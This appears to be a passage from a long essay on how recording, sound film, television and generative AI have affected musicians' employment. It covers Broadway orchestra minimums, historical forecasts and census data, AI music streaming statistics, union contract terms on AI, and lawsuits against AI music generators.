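New Music USA's *A View from a Broadway Producer* argues that producers object only to "padding the payroll" and often hire more players than the contract requires. It also argues that the minimums override the composers, directors and orchestrators who should decide how a show sounds. This is a good criticism of how the minimums work, because the same rock musical might have to hire 18 players at the Imperial but only three at the Booth, and no musical principle explains the difference.

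But the producers' conduct in 2003 undermined their artistic case. The shows they rehearsed with virtual orchestras already had scores for live players, so replacing those players was a way to keep running during a strike and had little to do with a show's artistic concept. The special situations clause already allowed a smaller orchestra where it suited the show. Money also mattered, since at the 2015–16 minimum wage, employing six fewer players saved $10,355 a week before premiums and benefits.

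The union's argument about sound is strongest for scores that call for a full orchestra. It is weaker as a defence of a fixed minimum in every large theatre, since an extra violin does little for a show built around a rock band. The minimums do more to protect jobs than to protect sound. On tour, by comparison, the contract let the producer decide how many players a production called for, according to Allegro's *Pamphlet B* (2005), and virtual orchestras were spreading on non-union tours. *Rage Against the Machine*, a law article critical of the federal ruling on the virtual orchestra Sinfonia, counts more than thirty productions that had used the system, including national tours of *Annie* and *Miss Saigon*. The Monitor found that nobody had used the technology on Broadway since the strike. Tours also have to fit many different pits, so the contract is probably not the only reason for the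 difference.

The minimums have done much less to keep the typical orchestra large. BroadwayWorld counts 78 new musicals since *Hamilton*, with a median orchestra of ten players. Producers can win an exception or book a theatre with a low minimum. Even in those theatres, some hire more musicians than they must. Newsday's *Musicals in theaters meant for plays could squeeze musicians* notes that *Fun Home* had eight in a theatre that required three.

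### The contract to 2028

BroadwayWorld describes the minimums as functionally unchanged since 2003, so they have outlasted the ten-year guarantee. In *A Deep Dive into the New Broadway Agreement*, Local 802's president, Cutler (2024), reports that the union sought new protection from "musician replacement technology" in 2024 and that the League refused all of its demands. Cutler also warned that the League might attack the minimums next.

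In 2025 the League made proposals about transferring shows that could have affected the minimums, but it withdrew them in October, AFM Local 802 told members in *Broadway Bargaining Updates* (2025). By then, 98 percent of the musicians who voted had authorized a strike, and the union had coordinated its bargaining with the actors from the start. The League and the union then dropped every proposal except those on wages and health contributions, according to Haines's *The Show Almost Didn't Go On* (2025).

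The resulting contract runs until 27 August 2028. It keeps the same minimums and adds no new limits on replacing musicians with electronics. Unless an earlier renewal changed the 1987 clause, a producer can still use any machine in the pit after hiring the required number of musicians.

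## What was forecast and what happened to musicians' work

In 1982, London musicians reportedly imagined "technicians" filling West End orchestra pits. Machines did take jobs there, as the 2004 cuts at *Les Misérables* showed, but most of the people left in that pit still played ordinary instruments.

Forecasts about music and machines often combine several predictions. A machine can change the number of jobs, the kind of work, the pay, and how much the public cares about music, and some of these can improve while others get worse. The forecasters usually also wanted something, such as a new law, a better contract or more customers.

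### Sousa and the phonograph companies

Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, expected children to stop practising once a machine could supply music at home. He thought amateurs would then disappear, along with "a host of vocal and instrumental teachers" and the country band, and that American taste would decline. He accused the machines' makers of trying to replace dance orchestras and public singers, but he thought only the machines and professional players would be left.

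Sousa admitted that he had a personal interest. Composers earned nothing from records or piano rolls of their music, and *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) shows that his essay was part of a campaign to change the copyright law. Sousa himself had orchestrated and conducted a successful *H.M.S. Pinafore* in 1879 that paid Gilbert and Sullivan no royalties. He warned that unpaid composers would stop writing or publishing. His prediction was never tested, because in 1909 Congress required companies to pay for the songs they recorded.

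In *Cromelin Replies to Sousa* (The Talking Machine World, 1906), Paul Cromelin, vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, answered with his own forecasts. He said that records would encourage people to sing and would give talented people in remote places something like lessons from the greatest artists. On jobs, he claimed that twenty women now earned good wages with a sewing machine for every one who had scraped by with a needle. His other example was the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds. People who did that work by hand had feared for their living. Cromelin thought an annual crop of ten million bales proved them wrong, but the size of the crop does not show what happened to them.

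In an interview in The Edison Phonograph Monthly, Thomas Edison said that nobody had lost a job to his office dictation machines, although shorthand teachers had been worried enough to sabotage them. He made no such claim about musicians, and he mentioned in passing that phonographs already supplied dance music in ballrooms. He predicted that records would not reduce piano playing and would help to sell Sousa's music. A piano dealer who was planning to open a large phonograph department went further in The Talking Machine World's *Piano Dealer Gets Wise* (1906), predicting that phonographs would eventually create demand for every kind of musical instrument.

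### The census totals

The American census counted players and music teachers together, so it does not show exactly what happened to the teachers in Sousa's forecast. The totals below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed occupation tables that follow it. The last column gives each total as a share of the whole labor force.

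| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Per 10,000 people in the labor force |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 32 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 37 |
| 1920 | 130,000 | 31 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 34 |
| 1940 | 167,000 | 32 |
| 1950 | 166,000 | 28 |
| 1960 | 198,000 | 29 |

The total was 26,000 higher in 1930 than in 1910, whereas it should have fallen sharply after 1906 if music teachers had vanished. It would still have been slightly higher without the 22,000 players whom cinemas employed at their peak, so teachers and players outside the cinemas had at least held their numbers, though not their share of the labor force. The 1910s fit Sousa's forecast better. The total fell by 9,000 that decade even though cinemas were hiring, so other musical work must have shrunk, possibly including teaching.

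*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, concludes that Sousa was right about music at home and completely wrong about the industry. It calls the recording industry the largest expansion of employment for working musicians in history. Census figures give little support to that claim. The number of musicians grew fastest between 1900 and 1910, when the record business was still young. Much of the growth in the 1920s came from silent cinemas, which needed live players. Between 1930 and 1950, as records and radio supplied a growing share of the music people heard, the number of musicians hardly changed while the labor force grew by 21 percent. The record industry did create new occupations, and *Dream machine* lists recording engineers, producers, sleeve designers and pressing-plant operators among them, but few of those jobs suited someone whose skill was playing an instrument.

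The flat total between 1930 and 1940 also does not show the collapse of theatre work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* warns that the censuses used different measures, "gainful workers" in 1930 and the labor force in 1940. Both measures included people who were out of work, so an organist who lost her cinema job in 1929 and was still looking for work as a musician in 1940 could appear in both totals.

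### Forecasts made during the collapse

TIME's *Music* (1929) asked whether American musicians would soon become obsolete, as horses had. The Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that sound film had put most of 140,000 professional musicians out of work. That cannot be right, because American theatres had employed only about 20,000 musicians. The newspaper also reported that symphony orchestras in the larger American cities faced extinction. They survived, and in 1942 Petrillo was still trying to bring the Boston Symphony into the AFM.

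Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, argued more broadly in the union's journal in May 1930 that new industries no longer grew fast enough to absorb the workers whom machines displaced. He even claimed that improving an existing machine never creates a new industry. He was right about the next few years, which mattered more to musicians who needed an income. Of the 101 displaced cinema musicians in the Washington survey of 1931, only 32 were known to have either full-time work in music or another occupation. But he was wrong about the economy over the next thirty years, since the American labor force grew from 49 million in 1930 to 68 million in 1960, and most of those people had jobs.

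### Why union membership is a poor measure of jobs

Hardie Ratcliffe, the MU's general secretary, made the bleakest forecast in June 1965, in a London newspaper column that Roy describes. He wrote that records and television would eventually lead to the "extinction" of the music profession, and suggested that musicians consider giving up making records. By Cloonan's figures, the union had 35,596 members in 1964 and 37,637 in 1984, so the forecast failed as a prediction of how many people would call themselves musicians.

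The MU had already survived something much worse, the arrival of sound film. Its membership fell from 19,753 in 1924, when cinemas were still hiring, to 6,772 in 1934, after sound film had arrived. It then rose to 10,181 in 1944 and 28,960 in 1954, almost 50% more than in 1924.

Those totals do not measure full-time work. Because of the MU's open recruitment after the Second World War, the later figures include people it had previously made little effort to sign up. The union also did not check whether members were still earning; Morton told One Two Testing in 1985 that those who weren't would presumably stop paying their subscriptions. Some members needed a union card to appear on television or tour abroad, even if they earned most of their money elsewhere.

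The AFM had 216,000 members in 1947, some of them in Canada, yet the 1950 census found only 166,000 musicians and music teachers in the United States. The census listed people under their main occupation, so its count of musicians excluded union members who mainly did other work, such as a dentist who played at weekends.

Recent counts depend just as much on definitions. Guitar World's *Nearly 1 In 1,000 Americans Is a Working Musician* reports Labor Department figures for 2010 of 176,200 musicians and singers, or 269,400 with composers, music directors and similar workers. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* counts 106,092 in 2024, 0.8 percent fewer than in 2018. Different ways of counting probably explain much of the 70,000 gap between the two sources, so it is not a reliable measure of jobs lost since 2010. Neither count can extend the older census series, which included music teachers.

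### Which jobs survived

Weber was more accurate when he made predictions about a particular kind of job. In a March 1931 article quoted in Smithsonian magazine, he wrote that the ticket seller would soon be the only living thing in a cinema. He expected recorded drama and vaudeville as well as recorded music. He was right about the orchestras, and theatre owners were soon cutting their live acts too. He overlooked the projectionists, whose union had grown by almost a third since 1926.

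According to *Labor Troubles*, a history of the unions' response to sound, Frank Gillmore, who ran the actors' union, feared that talking pictures might do similar damage to Broadway plays. Broadway kept its live performers, and 18 musicals had orchestras when the musicians went on strike in 2003. But producers could save money without removing every player, and those orchestras have since become smaller, a less dramatic outcome than Gillmore or the London musicians of 1982 had feared.

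Ratcliffe's column looks better on this measure too. He blamed commercial television for the disappearance of hundreds of theatres that had employed orchestras. The MU could lose those jobs without losing members, because guitarists who joined to play in clubs replaced theatre violinists in the totals. If "the profession" meant steady work in a theatre orchestra, much of it was disappearing, but Ratcliffe mistakenly treated that work as the whole of music.

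In 1985 Morton forecast that drummers would become programmers of drum machines. He was predicting what kind of work they would do, not how much of it there would be. He expected some drumming to survive unchanged, since a drum machine would rarely be wanted at Ronnie Scott's jazz club. He was right that programming rhythms would become musical work, and some MU members were already doing it. But producers didn't have to hire former drummers to do it. Composers with home studios could programme the drums themselves, as some already did with every other part. Drum programming could therefore become musical work, as Morton forecast, while many drummers lost work.

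### How television changed entertainers' pay

None of these forecasts dealt with how the money would be divided among performers. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that when a technology lets performers reach a larger audience, the best of them win customers from everyone else. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested this theory on the spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s.

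Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people at a time, so a region needed many entertainers. Koenig's model describes their pay with a simple formula:

ln p = c − k ln w

Here p is the share of entertainers who earn more than w, and c and k are constants. The constant k gets smaller when reaching a large audience becomes cheaper. If k is 2, then for every 10,000 entertainers who earn more than $1,000, 100 earn more than $10,000 and one earns more than $100,000. If television lowers k to 1.5, those numbers rise to about 316 and 10. The theory also predicts fewer mid-paying jobs and fewer jobs overall, because stars take other performers' audiences.

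Early television made a good test because stations had to film live, near their antennas. Each new station therefore gave local entertainers a much larger audience. The government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places got stations first, so a station's opening did not depend on how well local entertainers were doing. Koenig compared 722 local labor markets across the censuses of 1940 to 1970, covering actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

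| Position in the US wage distribution | Effect of a local station on the share of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | Doubled, from about 4 to 8 percent |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, though the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Small increase |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Decrease |
| Bottom quarter | Increase |

Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in places that could receive a television signal. This estimate is much less certain than the effect at the top, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 1 percent to about 22 percent. When Koenig adjusted for differences in population, the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In the 2019 version of the study, Koenig also found that spending at ordinary live entertainment fell, as one would expect if people were staying home to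 watch.

In 1948 the government discovered that it had miscalculated how far apart television stations had to be to avoid interfering with one another, and it stopped issuing licences for four years. Entertainers' pay and employment did not change in the same way in places that had been next in line for a station but did not get one, which suggests that television caused the changes elsewhere. In the places that did get stations, television had no effect on the top pay of doctors, engineers and managers.

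The local winners soon lost their advantage. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, producers could record a show once and send it to every station. By 1970 the difference between places with and without early stations had disappeared. One of Koenig's examples is Korla Pandit, an organist whose programme made him a favourite in Los Angeles. He failed to become a national star, and national distribution left him with roughly the work he might have had without television. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

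The study pools five occupations, so it does not show how much of the loss fell on musicians. Koenig told the American Economic Association, in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), that these effects appear only where two mediocre performers cannot replace one very good one. That describes a featured organist better than a second violinist, whom a competent deputy could replace for the evening. But sound film had produced a similar pattern among ordinary orchestral players, as a few hundred earned excellent wages in Hollywood while theatres dismissed thousands.

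Musicians' pay is still unusually unequal. Data USA puts the average for American musicians and singers at $39,480 in 2024, against $69,878 for all workers. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.608, compared with 0.474 nationally. Some of that inequality probably reflects part-time work rather than stars' high earnings.

Koenig's results also show that Ratcliffe was right that television could destroy live work, at least if Britain resembled the United States. But the loss Koenig found was 13 percent, far less than the disappearance of live work altogether.

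### Whether people stopped caring about music

Sousa and Cromelin disagreed about whether machines would ruin American taste or improve it. There is no good way to settle this because they used different standards. If someone listened to a record of a great tenor instead of a neighbour playing the piano, Cromelin would have counted that as better music and Sousa as a poorer musical life. It is easier to check what people chose to listen to and whether they kept playing instruments themselves.

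Weber predicted in 1931 that the public would tire of mechanical music and want "the real thing". But *Exhibition*, a history of how sound changed cinemas, describes audiences as giving up silent film "with few regrets", and quotes a film historian who finds their sudden enthusiasm for talking pictures mysterious. The public had still not tired of mechanical music in 1965, when Ratcliffe complained that most people heard music only from records and the radio. He took this as proof that music had become "debased and cheapened", but it also meant that a great many people were listening.

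Amateur playing declined but did not disappear. *Dream machine* accepts that records reduced music-making at home, though it gives no figures. Forty years after Sousa's essay, nearly 100,000 AFM members still earned part of their income by playing, and many more people must have played without pay. Warfield notes that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has since used the essay to discuss a new rise in amateur creativity, with people using digital tools to make and share their own work.

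### Why a recovering total does not mean that players recovered

The MU's membership more than quadrupled between 1934 and 1954, but the totals don't show whether the cinema musicians had returned. Even if every member from 1924 had still belonged in 1954, more than 9,000 of the members that year would have been newcomers, and the real number was certainly much higher. Morton recalled that the union's new recruits after the arrival of sound films came from the early dance bands, and that existing members regarded them with some suspicion. Dance bands needed saxophonists far more than they needed cellists from the cinemas.

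Finding out what happened to displaced workers requires following the same people over time. *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen 2020) did this for film actors, using data on nearly 10,000 people who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. The change to sound coincided with a substantial increase in the number of careers that ended, among minor actors as well as stars. A count of actors could miss this, because a newcomer who replaced a silent actor would leave the total unchanged.

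The Washington survey is the closest equivalent for musicians, but it covered one city and questioned players only once, soon after they lost their jobs. Some of the 22 who had not worked since may have found music jobs later in the 1930s. Others had already left the trade for good, and the longer the recovery took, the less it could help any of them. A British cellist who lost a cinema job at 35 in 1930 was 59 by the time the MU published its healthy figures for 1954.

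## Musicians' agreements and lawsuits over generative AI

The AFM knew roughly how many theatre musicians lost their jobs after 1928 because it collected a levy from each of them. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count of jobs lost to generative AI. It would be hard to do, because a producer who generates a track with AI instead of hiring a guitarist doesn't dismiss anyone, and the guitarist may never hear that the job existed. There is better evidence of how much generated music reaches listeners and of what musicians have won in their contracts.

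### Many uploads and few listeners

Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a finished song, with lyrics, singing and a full band. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement by the French streaming company Deezer, describes a test by the polling firm Ipsos in which 97 percent of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Flipping a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, but only 3 percent of the listeners did, so many probably mistook the AI songs for human ones, unless a lot of them declined to guess. Three songs are a tiny sample, and Deezer may have picked good ones. Still, in 1985 John Morton of the MU was counting on some people to insist on the sound of real strings, and such listeners might now need a label to know which strings are real.

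By October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that such tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time, but they accounted for 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025 Deezer judged up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated play counts to collect royalties. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could have been as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

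People may listen to AI tracks more on other services, because Deezer keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has a reason to make the number of AI uploads look alarming.

People come across AI-generated music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. However, the two figures describe different groups of people, and one AI track among hundreds makes up little of a person's listening.

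In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted labels on AI music, and 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated tracks. Giving an opinion like this takes as little effort as signing up for the Music Defense League did in 1930. But Deezer planned to add a setting before the end of 2026 that would let subscribers hide AI tracks from their search results, a choice that cinema audiences lacked. The number who use it will be better evidence of what listeners want than any survey. The setting won't help musicians who play on advertisements, because viewers don't choose the music.

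### The CISAC forecast

The best-known forecast of income lost to generative AI comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. In December 2024 it published a study by the consultants PMP Strategy, who estimated that nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028 and that the loss that year could reach €4 billion.

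The consultants estimated that AI music would account for about 20 percent of streaming revenue in 2028 and about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue. Their forecast is a scenario built on those assumptions, not a record of earnings already lost. CISAC was also campaigning for AI companies to pay its members. The forecast covers creators' royalties, so it does not show how much players would lose in session fees.

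The streaming estimate looks too high so far. AI tracks' share of listening on Deezer would have to grow seven to twenty times in two years to reach 20 percent. That could happen, but generated tracks already make up more than half of daily uploads and still attract few listeners. The estimate for music libraries is harder to dismiss. Producers who use library music rarely care who the artist is, and a library could stop hiring players without any effect on streaming figures. London's session musicians have already lost this kind of work twice, first to Cologne and then to synthesizers, so they have reason to worry.

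### What the film contract covers

The American Federation of Musicians' (AFM) agreement with the big Hollywood studios runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2027. *AFM Musicians Ratify Motion Picture Agreements*, an announcement by the union's Los Angeles branch, AFM Local 47, quotes AFM president Tino Gagliardi calling the agreement a "monumental victory" and presents its AI terms as keeping human creativity at the heart of the industry. The AI terms in the AFM's *Basic Theatrical Motion Picture Agreement of 2024* (2024) are much narrower than this description suggests.

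A studio owes musicians money for AI music only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone gave the AI system a specific recording that musicians had made under the agreement on or after 7 July 2024.
2. The purpose was to create new and substantially different music for a film the agreement covers.
3. The finished music clearly gives the impression that musicians are playing an instrument, melody or composition that was not in that recording.

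The first condition excludes the most obvious use of a generator, which is prompting it with text. A studio that types "tense strings, slow build" has not given the generator a recording, so under these terms it owes nothing and does not have to tell the union. The same is true if the studio uses an orchestral score from 1995.

The agreement also exempts AI that does what studios already did with older software, such as changing the pitch of a recording or making one violin sound like several. A studio can therefore record one violinist, multiply the sound with AI and owe nothing to the rest of the section, which is the kind of saving that Morton said the MU might oppose.

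Where the terms apply, the pay is fairly good. The table shows what each player on the original recording receives for every 15 minutes of AI music in the finished film.

| Recording given to the AI system | If players made it for the same film | If players made it for another film |
|---|---|---|
| Several players | Three hours' pay at the rate for electronic multitracking | The same, plus one session fee |
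| One player on one instrument, with a result that also sounds like one player | Two session fees | Three session fees |

These payments come on top of the fee for the original session, and the studio must also contribute to health and pension funds. If a film uses the same ten minutes of AI music twice, the studio pays for twenty minutes. The MU's 1978 agreement let a library publisher take up to 20 minutes of music from a three-hour session, so a studio that gives three hours' pay for 15 minutes gets less music per paid hour than the publisher could. A producer who starts from a full orchestra's recording may save on studio time but will not save much on players' pay.

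However, the money goes to the musicians on the original recording, who may not be the ones who lose work. Suppose a studio records a string quartet and uses AI to turn the piece into brass music. Each string player receives a payment, while the trumpeters the studio might have hired get nothing. Petrillo's fund did nearly the reverse, paying musicians who had not made the records.

The studio does not need a player's consent for any of this. It must notify the union and name the players, but has until 30 days after the film's first showing to do so. The union can ask for meetings twice a year about the studios' AI plans, subject to confidentiality. If a studio breaks the rules, the only remedy is money, so the union cannot force it to remove the music from the film. The AI terms do not restrict training.

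Studios face stricter rules when they send scoring to an orchestra in Prague than when they replace the same sessions with text-prompted AI. A studio that makes a film in the United States or Canada must normally do any scoring there too. It can earn hours for scoring such a film abroad by hiring musicians in either country to score films made elsewhere. It must normally notify the union 30 days before the scoring abroad begins, and it can exchange up to 7,000 hours a year without a penalty. The AI terms set no such limit on replacing the sessions with text-prompted AI.

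The agreement defines "musicians" as humans only, which stops a studio from passing off software as a musician but doesn't require it to hire anyone. The television agreement protects jobs more directly because it requires a certain number of scoring hours, much like the guarantee that the breakaway Musicians Guild won in 1958. But each payment for 15 minutes of AI music gives the producer credit for three of those hours, so the producer can meet part of the requirement without recording any musicians.

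### Singers have AI terms on records before instrumentalists do

American session singers belong to a different union, SAG-AFTRA, which already has AI terms with the record companies. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) explains the rules for a digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a particular singer. A company must give the singer at least 48 hours' notice of a session to create a replica and pay for the session time. Session singers then receive at least the rate for three "sides", or roughly three songs, per project.

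The union also won payment for synthetic voices that don't imitate a particular singer. A company that releases such a vocal pays no session fee, but it must pay the singers' distribution fund the same streaming royalties as if a person had sung it. This resembles Petrillo's idea of charging for the machine's performance and giving the money to other performers. SAG-AFTRA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) runs only to 31 December 2026, so the singers will soon have to defend these terms.

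Instrumentalists do not yet have an agreement with equivalent terms. According to *Human Made Human Paid*, the American Federation of Musicians' campaign website, the union was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November 2026. The talks concern the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which covers the major companies' recordings in the United States and Canada.

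The union's slogan is "consent, credit, compensation". Houghton (2026), in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, gives the details:

- Musicians could approve or refuse the use of their recorded performances to train generators or build synthetic instruments and voices.
- The companies would have to identify players whose performances went into the training data.
- Players would get a direct share of licence fees and royalties from AI companies.

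The first demand goes well beyond the film agreement, which gives players no veto. It would also be awkward to apply, because an orchestral track may have forty players and any one of them could veto licensing the recording. The union might well accept money in exchange for weaker consent rights, as it has in films.

The AFM is collecting signatures again, as it did in 1930, but it now insists that it isn't fighting the technology. "We don't want to stop the advancement of technology," the composer and AFM member Will Wells told Houghton. In the robot advertisements, the union asked theatre owners to bring back live players, while its current campaign is mostly about sharing the money. Public sympathy may be more useful now than it was then, because the union is negotiating with companies that still sign contracts with it and have publicly presented themselves as defenders of human artists.

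### The record companies' lawsuits and licences

The major record companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying their recordings to train music generators. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both companies, in deals that included licences for new services. Under Warner's deal, Suno promised to introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its old ones. Warner said that artists could choose whether to let users generate music with their names, voices and likenesses. That choice is valuable mainly to stars, because few users would type a session drummer's name.

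Universal and Sony still had no deal with Suno when it released its v6 model, which Suno said it had developed in partnership with the music industry. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the two companies argue Suno indirectly trained the new models on unlicensed music. If they are right, retiring an old model does not necessarily remove the influence of the recordings used to train it.

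| Dispute | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Universal against Udio | Settled with a licence in autumn 2025 |
| Warner against Suno and Udio | Settled with licences in autumn 2025 |
| Universal and Sony against Suno | A second suit, filed on 18 September 2026 |
| Sony against another generator, apparently Udio | A second suit, after a judge refused to expand the first |
| Owners of Elvis Presley and Eminem music rights against Suno | Sued in November 2026 |
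| GEMA against OpenAI | GEMA won in Munich in November 2025 |
| GEMA against Suno | Munich judgment by September 2026; Suno was considering an appeal |

PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the September complaint covers 60,202 recordings. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the theoretical maximum is about $9 billion. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the total would be about $45 million. A court could lower these totals by counting each album as one work, but the possible damages help explain why an AI music company might prefer to buy a licence.

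The main defence in these American cases is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. According to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026), an important ruling on it was expected in summer 2026. More claims followed, including the New York case in the table (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*) and the November suits over Presley's and Eminem's music (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

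The German cases concern songwriters. GEMA, which collects their royalties, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and reproduced them for users, and that both the memorization and the reproduction infringed copyright. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Suno disagreed with the later judgment against it and was examining its options.

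Songwriters' societies have also begun to sell collective licences, which let an AI company pay one organization for the work of many writers. STIM, the Swedish society, launched one in September 2025. Collective licences avoid thousands of separate negotiations, much as PPL did for British restaurants that played records. But the money goes to songwriters and publishers, so a bass player who invented a famous line in the studio without a writing credit would get nothing.

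In Britain, the MU opposed a December 2024 government proposal to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. British performers have one legal advantage, since copying a recording of their performance requires their consent. But session players usually sign that right over to the record company, so any share of an AI licence would depend on their contracts.

### Do session players receive any of the money?

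In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued companies in the Universal and Warner groups in New York, claiming that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The Swedish news site Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026) reported that Universal wanted to resolve the dispute through negotiation and that Warner was "disappointed" by the suit.

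The case depends on Article 21(a) of the recording agreement. According to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026), the union considers AI training a "new use" of a recording, which would require the companies to notify the union and negotiate payment for the players. The companies reply that the article contains no rate for AI and that the two sides should settle the price in bargaining, not in federal court.

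The missing rate doesn't defeat the union's claim, because a clause about new uses would be of little value if it covered only uses that already had a price. But the companies have a better argument about the remedy, since a judge may be reluctant to set a royalty that the two sides never agreed on. The union could therefore be right about the clause but win only an order to negotiate.

In mid-September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the companies' request to dismiss the case (for Warner's request, see also Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*). If he lets the case continue, the companies may have to disclose their AI licences and which recordings they handed over. That would help the union even before a verdict, because it is now asking for a share of deals whose terms are confidential.

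The union also accuses the companies of hypocrisy for telling the courts in 2024 that AI generators harmed human creators, then arguing that musicians had no claim to the licence money. The accusation is effective publicity but a weaker legal argument, because a company can own a copyright worth protecting without owing a particular musician a share; what it owes depends on the contract.

In this dispute, the union is trying to get money from the companies for the people who made the recordings. In the recording musicians' revolt of 1956, by contrast, players objected that their union was giving their money to other musicians.

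### What a refusal to record could still achieve

The AFM's bans of the 1940s worked by stopping the supply of new records. Record companies survived for a while on stockpiled masters, but each master could supply only the song recorded on it. A music generator trained on existing recordings can produce any number of new songs, so Suno's existing models would work just as well if every AFM member stopped recording.

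A strike would do little to the AI companies, which mostly don't hire session players. But the AFM may be able to pressure the record companies, as Petrillo did, because they own the copyrights that the AI companies need. American copyright in a recording does not prevent anyone from imitating its sound, but it may prevent an AI company from copying the recording for training. If the courts reject the AI companies' fair use defence, the record companies can demand a licence, and the union can demand part of the fee as a condition of supplying musicians for new sessions.

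It is uncertain how much the record companies would fear a strike. According to Deezer's figures, listeners still overwhelmingly choose human-made music, so the companies need new records from new artists. But many pop producers can make those records with a singer and a laptop, without a union orchestra. A strike would probably do more damage to film studios that want a large orchestral score. The studios' agreement with the musicians expires in April 2027. In a strike, the studios would have to decide whether AI-generated music, a library track or an orchestra abroad was good enough for an expensive film.

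Contracts could also give musicians some control over old recordings, which Decca's 1943 royalty did not cover. If the "new use" clause covers AI training, it applies to sessions finished years ago, and each recording in the catalogue could earn musicians further payment instead of just helping record companies survive a strike. The New York case could therefore be more valuable to session players than another recording ban.

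Performers may also have a claim that record companies cannot license away. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), an article on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, points out that owning a recording does not automatically include the performer's right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. An AI company that sold an imitation of a famous guitarist might therefore need the guitarist's permission as well as the record company's. The argument is promising for performers with a recognizable voice or style, but much less useful to a section violinist in a film orchestra, whose job is to blend in with the other violins.

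Players can still refuse to record new training material. A company that wants clean recordings of individual notes, or of each instrument in a band separately, may have to commission them. But as with the Mellotron's tapes, players would have to ask for a continuing royalty before the session, because the company won't need the players afterwards.

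## Screenwriters, actors, journalists and translators bargaining over generative AI

American screenwriters went on strike from May to September 2023, and actors from July to November. Both groups won rules on generative AI a few months before the AFM negotiated any for film musicians. Journalists have won rules one newsroom at a time. Most translators are freelancers with no common employer, and competition law often prohibits them from setting prices together.

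The table puts the five questions from the musicians' disputes to each profession.

| | Screenwriters | Actors | Politico's journalists | Freelance translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do they want? | A first writer's pay and credit | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Notice, bargaining and human editing | A full rate for each job |
| What can they withhold? | Scripts, across the whole industry | Performances, including those of stars | Their work, at one company | Their own work, one client at a time |
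| What can replace them? | AI drafts | Replicas and wholly artificial performers | AI summaries and reports | Machine translation, or a cheaper translator |
| Who gains? | Writers whom studios hire | Mainly performers whom producers copy | Staff under the contract | Mostly clients and agencies |
| How long does it last? | Until May 2030 | Until June 2030 in film, October 2028 in games | As long as the clause survives | No agreement to expire |

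### Screenwriters and the first draft

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) made AI less useful for cutting writers' pay, though it did not keep AI out of Hollywood. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay, so a studio could have saved money by generating a poor script and hiring someone to fix it. The 2023 contract established that AI is not a writer. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, explains that someone who receives an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, for both pay and credit.

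Credit is worth a lot of money because reuse payments go to the credited writers. These payments now total $89,370 over three years for a one-hour Netflix episode, according to the WGA (2026) summary of the 2026 contract.

The 2023 contract also stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios can still give writers AI-generated material, according to the law firm Akin's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, but they must disclose it. The pay rule covers only previously unpublished and unexploited material, so an AI-written novel already on sale might still count as a source, and the screenwriter as its adapter.

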